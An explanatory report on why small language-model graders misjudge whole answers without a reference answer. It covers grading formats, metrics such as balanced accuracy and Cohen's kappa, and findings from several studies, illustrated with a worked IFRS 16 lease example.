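# Why small language models misjudge whole answers, and what checklist grading changes

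## How a language model grades an answer and how graders are tested

In grading by language model, one language model scores the answers of another. The scoring model, called the grader (or "judge" in much of the literature), reads a question and an answer and writes a judgement, which a program turns into a mark. Developers use these marks to compare models on benchmarks, filter training data, compute rewards during reinforcement learning and monitor models in use. A few lines of code can mark a multiple-choice question by matching a letter against a key, but essays, proofs and worked calculations need a grader because human examiners are slow and expensive.

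*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice of grading answers with a language model its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and systematically compared the models' verdicts with human ones. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

Preference is a looser standard than correctness, though, because a reader may prefer a clear wrong answer to a muddled right one. In an exam or a set of accounts, that preference doesn't make the answer correct.

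### What the grader reads and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the operation as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the material to grade and C is the context around it: the instructions, and anything else the grader should know. The sign ⊕ joins the two into one text, P is the probability distribution that the model assigns to possible continuations, and E is the evaluation that comes out, whether a score, a label, a choice or a sentence. A grader has only two sources of knowledge about the right answer, its training and C. Studies that fill C differently therefore set their graders different tasks, even if they all ask for the same one-word verdict.

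Papers differ in what they give the grader. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) shows it only the question and the candidate answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) adds a reference answer, meaning an answer known to be correct. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) supplies a rubric, the written scoring standard for a question. Lin's rubrics contain the official answer and, where the exam board publishes them, criteria with defined levels. Writers use "rubric" in different senses. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), it means a single yes/no requirement, and many other writers use it for a list of criteria with no reference answer.

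Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, print their prompts in full. The prompt without a reference answer tells the grader to act as an impartial judge, identify any mistakes, explain its analysis and end with "correct" or "incorrect" in a fixed format that a program can find. The prompt with a reference answer adds that the reference is always right and that the grader should begin by comparing the two answers. They sampled each judgement five times and took the majority. They had to exclude one grader, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 2B, because it too often missed the required format.

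Laddha and colleagues also vary how much the grader may write before it decides. One setting allows ten tokens (word fragments), enough for a single word, and the other allows 8,192, enough for a long step-by-step argument. If their program can't extract a verdict from the reply, they count the reply as an error.

### A lease question

One question can serve as the example for most of what follows. It comes from BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions that Krumdick and colleagues built with financial professionals. Graders without a reference answer did well mainly on the questions they could answer themselves. The questions come in pairs, and the first question in this pair is how IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases, treats short or low-value leases. The standard permits a simple treatment, in which the firm spreads the payments evenly over the lease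 as an expense, and it lists telephones as an example of a low-value asset.

The follow-up gives figures. On 1 April 2023 Abigail leases telephones for two years. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. What appears in her financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2023? The reference answer takes three steps:

- Annual expense: (3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000) / 2 = 10,500.
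- Expense for the nine months from April to December: 10,500 × 9/12 = 7,875.
- Accrual, the part of that expense not yet paid: 7,875 − 3,000 = 4,875.

Now take a wrong answer, invented for illustration and not part of BFF-Bench:

> Telephones are low-value assets under IFRS 16, so Abigail can use the simplified treatment and recognise the lease payments evenly over the term. The payments total $21,000 over two years, an annual expense of $10,500. Since she has paid $3,000 to date, her 2023 statements show a lease expense of $10,500 and an accrued expense of $7,500.

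The answer doesn't account for the lease starting in April, which means only nine months of expense belong to 2023. Its accounting treatment and total are right, and the final subtraction follows from the figure before it. No sentence looks odd by itself, so a grader has to check the dates in the question to find the error.

### Four formats

A holistic verdict is a single judgement of the whole answer as correct or incorrect. The right verdict for the invented lease answer is "incorrect", because any wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. BFF-Bench's human annotators applied the same strict standard.

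In numerical scoring, the grader places the answer on a scale. Gu and colleagues list 1 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 as common scales, along with continuous ones from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Scores allow for partial credit, but someone has to decide what the numbers mean. The invented lease answer could get a 2 because both final figures are wrong, or a 4 because only one step is missing. Anyone who needs a pass or fail result also has to choose a cut-off. Laddha and colleagues use 4 out of 5 for one of their measures. At that cut-off, a lenient grader would pass the lease answer and a strict one would fail it, though both may have identified the same mistake.

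A checklist replaces the single judgement with separate yes/no questions, called items. For the lease, the grader might be asked whether the answer gives an annual expense of 10,500, whether it charges 7,875 to 2023, and whether it states an accrual of 4,875. The invented answer gets one yes and two noes. A rule then combines these into a result. Under the strictest rule, all-must-pass, a single no fails the answer. Peng and colleagues prefer yes/no items to graded ones because human annotators can label them reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs its own design and much more subjective calibration. Lin's criteria fall between a checklist and a score, since each has defined levels and some have more than two.

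In pairwise comparison, the grader receives two answers and picks the better one or the correct one. Krumdick and colleagues show each pair twice, with the order reversed, and record a tie if the choice changes, because some graders favour whichever answer comes first. The result only ranks the two answers against each other. If both answers to the lease question are wrong, a grader with only two options must still pick a winner, so Gu and colleagues describe a four-option version that includes "both bad". Comparison also scales badly because, as Zheng and colleagues noted, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

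### Why cheap graders, and how small is small

Grading requires many repeated judgments. Laddha and colleagues collected 64,824 verdicts for each setting of each grader they tested. Checklists multiply the number of judgments. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) presents 24 investment-banking tasks, each with 67 to 128 yes/no criteria written by experts, for a total of 2,464. With one call per criterion, grading one model once on those tasks takes 2,464 calls, and a developer who tests a new version every week has to repeat them each time.

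Commercial graders have drawbacks besides price. Laddha and colleagues point out that using one sends data outside the local network, that the vendor may change the model without notice, and that waiting for replies takes time. Running a model on one's own graphics card avoids the first two problems and can reduce the third.

Researchers usually measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Bi and colleagues put the line between small and large at 14 billion, and Laddha and colleagues test sixteen graders from 0.6 to 14 billion. In *RocketEval*, a checklist method, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) test models as small as Gemma-2-2B. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish parameter counts, so studies classify those models by price tier instead. Lin's inexpensive graders are GPT-5.6 Luna, from the small tier of OpenAI's family, and Claude Sonnet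 5, from the middle tier of Anthropic's. In this report, a small grader is an open model with up to about 14 billion parameters or a model in the cheapest tier of a commercial family. Luna fits this definition, although Sonnet 5 strictly does not.

Newer small models can grade much better than older ones of nearly the same size. Peng and colleagues gave the same yes/no items about long research reports to Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, and Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba released in 2026. On a scale where guessing scores 50, the older model scored 51.6 and the newer one 88.1. The gap was narrower on transcripts of coding agents, which average about 49,000 tokens. There the older model scored 61.7 and the newer one 71.6.

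Cheap commercial models have improved too. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 tiers scores of 59, 55 and 51 (Luna) on its Intelligence Index, each at its maximum reasoning setting. In The Decoder's 2026 report on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, Luna ties on that index with GPT-5.4, the best grader of coding transcripts in Peng and colleagues' test. A tie on a general index doesn't show that the two models grade equally well, but it does show that a cheap model isn't necessarily weak. According to the research group Epoch AI, models that run on a single top-end gaming card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the practical lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. A failure found in an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is therefore weak evidence about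 a cheap grader in late 2026, unless newer models show the same failure.

### Measuring a grader

Testing a grader requires a set of answers whose correctness is already known. For BFF-Bench, Krumdick and colleagues collected three expert labels per answer and discarded the 14% of cases across their two question sets that ended without a clear consensus. Laddha and colleagues used a program to extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. These methods can disagree when an answer reaches the correct accrual of 4,875 through faulty steps. The BFF-Bench guidelines cover intermediate steps and would mark it wrong, while a program that checks only the last figure would mark it correct. Lin had no human raters and instead used two artificial answer sheets. The official answers should earn nearly full marks, and a blank sheet should earn nothing. This test catches a broken grader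 but cannot show whether a grader would detect an error such as nine missing months.

Suppose a grader gives holistic verdicts on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, with these results:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| All answers | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The false pass rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false fail rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 1 out of 50, or 2%. Krumdick and colleagues call these the false positive and false negative rates. Bi and colleagues have a separate column for the share of wrong answers caught, which is 100% minus the false pass rate. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (49 + 5) / 100 = 54%.

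A grader's accuracy depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers it marks. If the same grader, with the same two error rates, marks 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, it passes 882 of the correct answers and fails 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy rises to 89.2%, although it is no better at spotting mistakes. With 100 correct answers and 900 wrong ones, its accuracy drops to 18.8%.

Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by averaging the share of correct answers passed and the share of wrong answers failed. Here it is (98% + 10%) / 2 = 54% for any mix of correct and wrong answers, and guessing at random would score 50%. It equals plain accuracy when half the answers are correct, as in the table.

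Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that this is the right measure when the purpose of grading is to compare models. If a model answers a share x of questions correctly, the share that the grader passes is

y = (pass rate on correct answers) × x + (false pass rate) × (1 − x).

If one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the grader in the table passes 96.4% of the first model's answers and 94.8% of the second's, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 1.6 points. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.08, the difference between the grader's pass rates for correct answers (0.98) and wrong answers (0.90). Statisticians call this difference Youden's J, and it always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the grader that was best at ranking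 models in 75.2% of them, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect if each rater kept its overall pass rate but handed out its passes at random. In the table pₒ is 0.54. The grader passes 94% of answers and half of them are correct, so pₑ = 0.94 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08. Zero is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For comparison, two groups of human annotators who labelled Peng and colleagues' items independently agreed on 90.4% of them, a kappa of 0.808.

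Kappa shares some of accuracy's weakness because it also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. With the error rates above, it is about 0.12 on the set with 900 correct answers and 0.02 on the set with 100, so kappas from data sets with different mixes are not directly comparable. Collot and colleagues also argue that correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant once the true labels are known. Many studies still report kappa. Pairwise tests of correctness avoid the sensitivity to the mix if every pair holds one correct and one wrong answer, as in Krumdick and colleagues' data, because each wrong choice then lowers the score by the same amount.

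Numerical scores need other statistics. Wei and colleagues report a correlation with human preferences. A rank correlation can be perfect even if the grader adds a point to every mark. Lin uses the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. A value of 1 means that the graders are interchangeable. Because this statistic compares graders only with one another, six graders that all wrongly give the invented lease answer full marks still count as agreeing completely about it.

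## Why judging a whole answer requires solving the question

A grader without a reference answer has two sound ways to judge a whole answer. It can work out the right answer itself, compare the candidate answer with it, and decide whether any difference matters. Or it can check the candidate's working line by line, which requires determining whether each line is right and whether any are missing.

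In the invented lease example, a grader that works out the question does the three calculations in the reference answer, gets 7,875 and 4,875, and fails the answer because it gives 10,500 and 7,500. A grader that checks the answer line by line ends up solving the question too. The accounting treatment, the total and the final subtraction are all right, but the claim that the 2023 statements show an expense of $10,500 is false. To find that error, the grader has to work out how much expense belongs to 2023 by counting the months from April and doing the multiplication that the answer left out.

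If the lease had started on 1 January 2023 and the later payments had kept their dates, the year would include twelve months of expense and the same answer would be correct. A grader that doesn't connect the start date with the expense must give the answer the same verdict in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, state the general condition. Let w be everything that an answer has to respect, y the answer, and a(y, w) the right verdict. The grader works with some reduced picture of w, written h(w). That picture is adequate only if

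h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every answer y.

In words, two situations that look the same to the grader must deserve the same verdict. Kumar and colleagues mainly have in mind facts the grader was never shown. A grader that can't do a sum is in much the same position, because it can't tell the January lease from the April lease.

Such a grader still has to return a verdict, so it can judge only how the answer reads: whether it uses the right terms, sounds confident and gives figures that agree with one another. The lease answer does well on all of these. Kumar and colleagues tried to improve such a grader by adding a detector for contradictions within the answer. On 400 answers in which human annotators had marked the errors, the grader found 30% of the errors with the detector, down from 65% without it. The detector reduced false alarms, but the errors contradicted the source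 documents, not other parts of the answers.

Judging by appearance works better on clumsy answers than on polished ones. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models grade one another's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly passed 32% of the incorrect maths answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason correctly from it, as the lease answer does.

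A grader can also fail a correct answer because it solved the problem incorrectly itself. Zhou and colleagues found that graders without an answer key tend to write their own solution and compare the answer against it. When graders failed correct answers to hard problems, their own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

### The No Free Labels experiment

Krumdick and colleagues tested the link between answering and grading by having the same models do both. They combined the 160 finance questions of BFF-Bench with 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark introduced by Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Nine analysts at a financial services company had written the finance questions, which took about an hour each to write, clean and check. The analysts then graded the answers with the reference in view, and Krumdick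 and colleagues helped grade the answers to the MT-Bench questions. Removing the unclear cases left 1,036 answers for single-answer grading.

Five of the six models also served as graders. Experts had already marked each model's own answers, so the researchers knew which questions each grader could answer. On the finance questions, GPT-4o was right 68.1% of the time, Phi-4 51.9%, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B 46.3% each, and Yi 1.5 34B 36.3%.

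The graders judged every answer with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human answer as the reference. The table shows how well they agreed with the experts on single answers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Grader | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
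| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

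Without a reference, four of the five graders agree with the experts far less on questions they got wrong themselves than on questions they got right. Agreement drops from 0.46 to 0.16 for GPT-4o, from 0.48 to 0.03 for Phi-4 and from 0.31 to 0.08 for Qwen. The margins of error on the lower figures range from 0.05 to 0.14, so Phi-4's agreement is indistinguishable from chance and the other two are barely above it. Yi is the exception, dropping only from 0.23 to 0.18, mostly because it grades poorly even on questions it answered correctly.

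These drops need careful interpretation because the other models probably also struggle with the questions a grader gets wrong. The two rows for each grader therefore cover different mixes of correct and wrong answers, which by itself shifts kappa. That may be why GPT-4o with a human reference appears to do better on questions it got wrong (0.81) than on those it got right (0.59). On F1, another measure of agreement, the two groups score nearly the same, at 0.84 and 0.86.

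Comparing results within a row avoids this problem, since the answers stay the same and only the reference changes. On the questions the models had got wrong, the human reference raises GPT-4o from 0.16 to 0.81, Phi-4 from 0.03 to 0.56 and Qwen from 0.08 to 0.56.

The graders struggled with questions they couldn't answer because they lacked the right answer, not because answers to harder questions are harder to read. If reading were the obstacle, a reference wouldn't help so much. The human references also contain the full chain of reasoning, so graders can compare each line of reasoning as well as the final answer.

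Over all questions, the cheaper Qwen 2.5 7B reaches a kappa of 0.63 with a human reference, while GPT-4o reaches 0.47 without one. A second prompt, written from scratch, gave the same two numbers. The difference between questions the grader could answer and those it couldn't also appears when graders choose between two answers.

### The grader's own answer as a key

The easiest way to get a key is to have the grader write it, but that key is wrong on the questions where the grader most needs help. Suppose the grader also leaves out the nine months. Its key then gives an expense of 10,500 and an accrual of 7,500, and a grader that follows it will pass the invented lease answer and fail the accountants' solution.

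The results of Krumdick and colleagues fit this. On questions they had got wrong, GPT-4o and Phi-4 gained nothing from using their own answers as references. Kappa rose to 0.23 for Llama and 0.21 for Qwen, still far below what they reached with the human reference. Writing an answer first can help, and it raises Qwen's kappa over all questions from 0.24 to 0.43, but it can't supply knowledge the model doesn't have.

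In the same experiment, the average false pass rate was also higher when a model graded its own answers than when it graded other models' answers, whatever reference it had. The gap was largest when the model had no reference or used its own. A human reference reduced both kinds of error and narrowed the gap. The gap may arise because a model that misread a question while answering it will probably misread it the same way while grading.

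Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar effect across model families. They studied 37 models on nine tasks and measured how similar two models' solutions were by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Graders accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Stronger solvers accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

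Part of the reason may be that strong models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any errors that remain after this checking are ones the model has already missed once. Using a grader from a different model family is therefore a sensible precaution, though that grader must also be able to solve the question.

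### Wrong and incomplete keys

A key written by a strong model and never checked can be bad in ways that nobody notices. MT-Bench supplies GPT-4's answers as references for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues went through all 40 and found 15 that were wrong, or that reached the right result by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference picks the right formula, loses a minus sign, and concludes that the area is 0 and that there is no triangle. The correct calculation is

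½ × |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ × |−3 − 3| = 3.

A grader that trusts this key fails every correct answer to the question.

To measure the damage, the researchers had people edit good references so that the style stayed the same and the final answer became wrong. They compared these with several alternatives on the questions that GPT-4o could answer. Across the five graders, kappa was:

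- 0.69 with the human reference
- 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer, once experts had confirmed that it was correct
- 0.50 with a reference that belonged to some other question
- 0.46 with no reference
- 0.21 with the subtly wrong reference

An irrelevant key did no harm overall, but a slightly wrong one was much worse than none. The slightly wrong key produced many false fails and few false passes, as expected if the grader follows the key even when it is wrong. The small difference between 0.69 and 0.61 suggests that an expert can check a model's answer instead of writing one from scratch, which should save some effort.

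Graders don't always follow the reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o one that swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and passed the correct answer. They saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts with thirteen graders. They replaced the reference answer to a factual question with a wrong name and counted a verdict as right if it followed the supplied reference. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 96.3% to 92.8% when the wrong name was plausible, and from 97.6% to 64.2% when it was a random name of the same type, such as an unknown person for a question about a famous goalkeeper. The graders often marked an answer wrong even though it matched the supplied reference exactly. Accuracy barely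 dropped when the substitute was the grader's own mistaken answer.

So even with a key, a grader's judgment still depends partly on what it would have answered. Larger models also had this problem, and some followed the key less faithfully than smaller models in the same family. Models that reason at length followed it more closely. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B fell only from 98.7% to 91.5% with random names, and GPT-5 from 98.4% to 95.7%. The instructions ask graders to follow the key, but doing so also makes these models less likely to correct a bad one. The errors that graders overrule tend to be glaring ones, which a person skimming the keys would probably catch anyway.

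An answer key can also be correct but incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, checked answers to general-knowledge questions and estimated that about 30% of those marked incorrect against the reference lists were factually correct. Their grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the list and otherwise uses a note drawn from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so the candidate answer can't influence it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader using only the reference list marked correct answers down by 0.198 on average, compared with 0.082 for FactForm. However, FactForm gave wrong answers slightly more credit, averaging 0.073 against 0.027. Grading still requires the right answer, but retrieval lets the grader look it up.

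Even a correct reference answer can mislead a grader when many other answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues asked a grader to find false sentences in news summaries. Given the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they added a good human-written summary, that rose to 70%, apparently because the grader treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. A reference is safer for the lease question, which has only one right set of figures.

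### When checking is easier than solving

Many people expect checking an answer to be easier than finding one, and for some questions it is. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can multiply the proposed factors together. Checking a finished Sudoku grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. In these cases, a grader can check the answer without knowing how to find it.

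Lu and colleagues compared how well models solved nine kinds of task with how well they graded answers to them. Grading was good relative to solving for Sudoku, for 3SAT (a logic puzzle in which a set of true/false values must satisfy every clause) and for two sets of school-level maths problems. It had no such advantage for questions on science, social science and common sense, where recognising the right fact takes about the same knowledge as recalling it. Matrix multiplication also fell in this group, because a model that checks a product entry by entry repeats the calculation. (A randomised shortcut does exist, Freivalds' algorithm, but the grader would have to think of using it.)

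The size of the advantage also depends on whether the grader is trying to show that an answer is wrong or that it is right. One visible contradiction is enough to fail an answer, and the grader may not need to know the subject to spot it. To pass an answer, the grader must be confident that nothing is wrong or missing.

The lease question falls between the two groups. It involves arithmetic, like school maths, and the answer names the accounting treatment, so the grader needn't recall it. But the grader can't check an accrual of 4,875 by substituting it back into an equation, and has to recalculate it from the dates and payments.

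Being better at solving problems helps a grader most on questions of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by how often their 15 models solved it, with 64 attempts per model. Across all problems, a model's balanced accuracy as a grader rose almost linearly with its ability to solve them, and on problems of medium difficulty the correlation was above 0.9. On hard maths problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% however capable the grader was, and on hard knowledge questions it hardly rose at all. GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B at filtering out wrong answers to hard problems because both models did it poorly.

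### Graders since 2024

All five graders in No Free Labels are models from 2024. Current models can answer many questions that those models could not, so by the argument so far, they should also be better at grading answers to those questions. But some questions are still too hard for them, and the newer models that write the answers make fewer of the obvious mistakes that a weak grader can catch.

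In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested graders in three languages. They first measured each grader's knowledge of the task, then added a reference answer to the prompt. Without the reference, the graders tended to credit wrong answers. Adding it reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human annotations generally matched the new verdicts. They recommend testing a grader on a sample with references before using it without them.

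Kumar and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's inexpensive 2025 model, judge answers to short factual questions. Its balanced accuracy was 64.5% with only the question and the answer, and 91.9% with a reference answer as well. Some of that gain comes from matching text, because a correct short answer often repeats the reference. Such repetition doesn't help the model catch wrong answers, and it caught 88% of them with the reference, compared with 85% with a passage of background facts.

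In the same experiment, hiding the question from the grader improved its balanced accuracy by 14.5 points. The grader rejected 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the model to produce its own answer and use it as a faulty key. If so, the result bears on how graders work without a key. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

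Paying for a stronger model doesn't make up for missing information either. On 1,100 claims about particular documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the document, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. With the document, all three scored 77.5% to 79.5%. This test is harsher than the lease question because reasoning can't recover a document the grader hasn't seen.

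*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations of why a request was denied, used the newest graders in this group of studies. GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B rated from 1 to 5 whether each explanation's stated reasons were correct, and gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5. Those ratings hardly distinguished explanations that would help the person from those that wouldn't. In a random pair of one helpful and one unhelpful explanation, the chance that the helpful one had the higher rating was only 56–62%, counting ties as half. The same prompt also asked the narrower question of whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. On that question, the chance rose to 97% for Luna, 92% for Gemma and 67% for Qwen. Some improvement was likely because the narrower question matches what the study was measuring, but it also specifies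 what the grader has to work out.

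## How small graders pass wrong answers as correct

When a small grader can't solve a question and has no reference answer, it mostly errs by passing wrong answers rather than failing correct ones.

### Grading without a reference answer

Bi and colleagues measured both kinds of error in JudgeBoard, released in November 2025. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, answered questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The researchers selected roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, including 93 wrong ones in algebra. Each grader read the question and the answer with its working, then wrote an evaluation ending in "correct" or "wrong".

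| Grader | Wrong answers caught: algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability | Overall accuracy in algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 3% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 9% | 14% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13% | 24% | 36% | 57% |
| Qwen3 14B | 34% | 37% | 51% | 67% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 34% | 41% | 43% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 27% | 41% | 61% |
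| Qwen3 32B | 52% | 78% | 78% | 76% |

Llama 3.2 3B passed 97% of the wrong algebra answers. The published figures imply that every grader in the table also passed at least about 97% of the correct ones, so nearly all the errors are wrong answers marked correct. A program that passed every algebra answer without reading it would be about 51% accurate. The 3B model was 52% accurate, a gain of roughly one correct verdict in 190. Size helps, but the model's generation matters too. Llama 3 70B caught fewer wrong answers than the much smaller Gemma 3 12B in all three branches.

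Overall accuracy is even more misleading when most of the answers are correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Gemma 3 4B graded with 81% accuracy but caught only 2 of the 28 wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B graded with 78% accuracy and caught 11. Llama scored higher on balanced accuracy, with 63.5% to Gemma's 52.5%.

Small graders do catch wrong answers to questions that are easy for them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 12B caught about 85% of the 68 wrong answers, nearly as many as the best large graders. On GSM-Plus, which alters the same kind of problem, for instance by changing the numbers, the best small grader caught only 39% of the 44 wrong answers. The large graders did no better on GSM-Plus, so something other than size caused the drop.

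Graders err in two different ways on hard questions. On GPQA, which tests expert knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, graders of all sizes passed almost every answer. Phi-4 accepted all 62 wrong physics answers, and Llama 3.3 70B caught about one. On the olympiad problems of OmniMATH, Gemma 3 12B rejected many correct answers along with wrong ones. In number theory it caught 75% of the wrong answers but failed 46% of the correct ones, a balanced accuracy of about 65%. Zhou and colleagues found the same ceiling on balanced accuracy for hard maths problems.

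Graders are also lenient on tasks very unlike a maths exam. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had graders check feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In *OSReward* (2026), graders decided whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, or about two to one among the strongest graders. These ratios compare counts, so they partly depend on how many failed attempts the test contained. Every grader's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as a success. A grader could easily make the same mistake with the invented lease answer.

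Stronger models sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) examines 4,530 answers to numerical questions about research on perovskite solar cells. Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers when it had no answer key, apparently because it couldn't confirm the figures, and 2.3% when it had one. Open graders of 8 and 14 billion parameters couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones without the key.

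The wording of the prompt may also affect whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 80% of Claude Haiku 4.5's 10 errors with a short prompt were lenient, compared with 29% of its 17 errors with a long one, though both samples are small. Anyone using a cheap grader should therefore expect leniency but measure both how often it passes wrong answers and how often it fails correct ones.

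### Grading with the reference answer in view

In SLMJury, published in June 2026, Laddha and colleagues showed sixteen graders the reference answer and told them to compare final answers and ignore the reasoning. The best small grader scored 89.6%, which seems to contradict JudgeBoard, but this task was much easier. Most of the answers were also correct, so a grader could score well by passing everything.

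The paper reports the accuracy of each of the two answering models. The average of the two accuracies is the score a grader would get by passing every answer. The table compares this baseline with Phi-4, the best grader, limited to ten tokens.

| Data set | Passing everything | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 69.7% | 97.0% |
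| MATH (competition maths) | 63.4% | 92.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 80.7% | 88.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 61.4% | 79.5% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 73.0% | 93.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 60.2% | 86.0% |
| All, weighted by size | 68.4% | 89.6% |

Phi-4 beats the baseline on every dataset, by 27 points on GSM-Plus and 29 on MATH but only 3 on ARC-Easy. Laddha and colleagues report that 60–65% of the three best graders' errors were false passes. Together with the overall figures, this implies that Phi-4 passed about 20% of the wrong answers and failed 5–6% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy would then be about 87%, so the headline figure mostly reflects real skill at comparing answers with a key.

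Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the answer key can affect a small model's grading. In JudgeBoard it passed 86–95% of the wrong MATH answers. In SLMJury it graded MATH answers with 91.1% accuracy, and about 37% of those answers were wrong. Even if all its errors were false passes, it would have passed only about a quarter of the wrong answers. Different models wrote the answers in the two studies, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

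Some small graders judge poorly even with an answer key. Limited to ten tokens, Qwen2.5 7B scored 60.8% on ARC-Easy, 24 points below the baseline, and it also fell below the baseline on the other four multiple-choice sets. Only 15% of the ARC-Easy answers were wrong, so most of its errors must have been correct answers that it marked wrong. When allowed to reason, it scored 85.9%, barely above the baseline.

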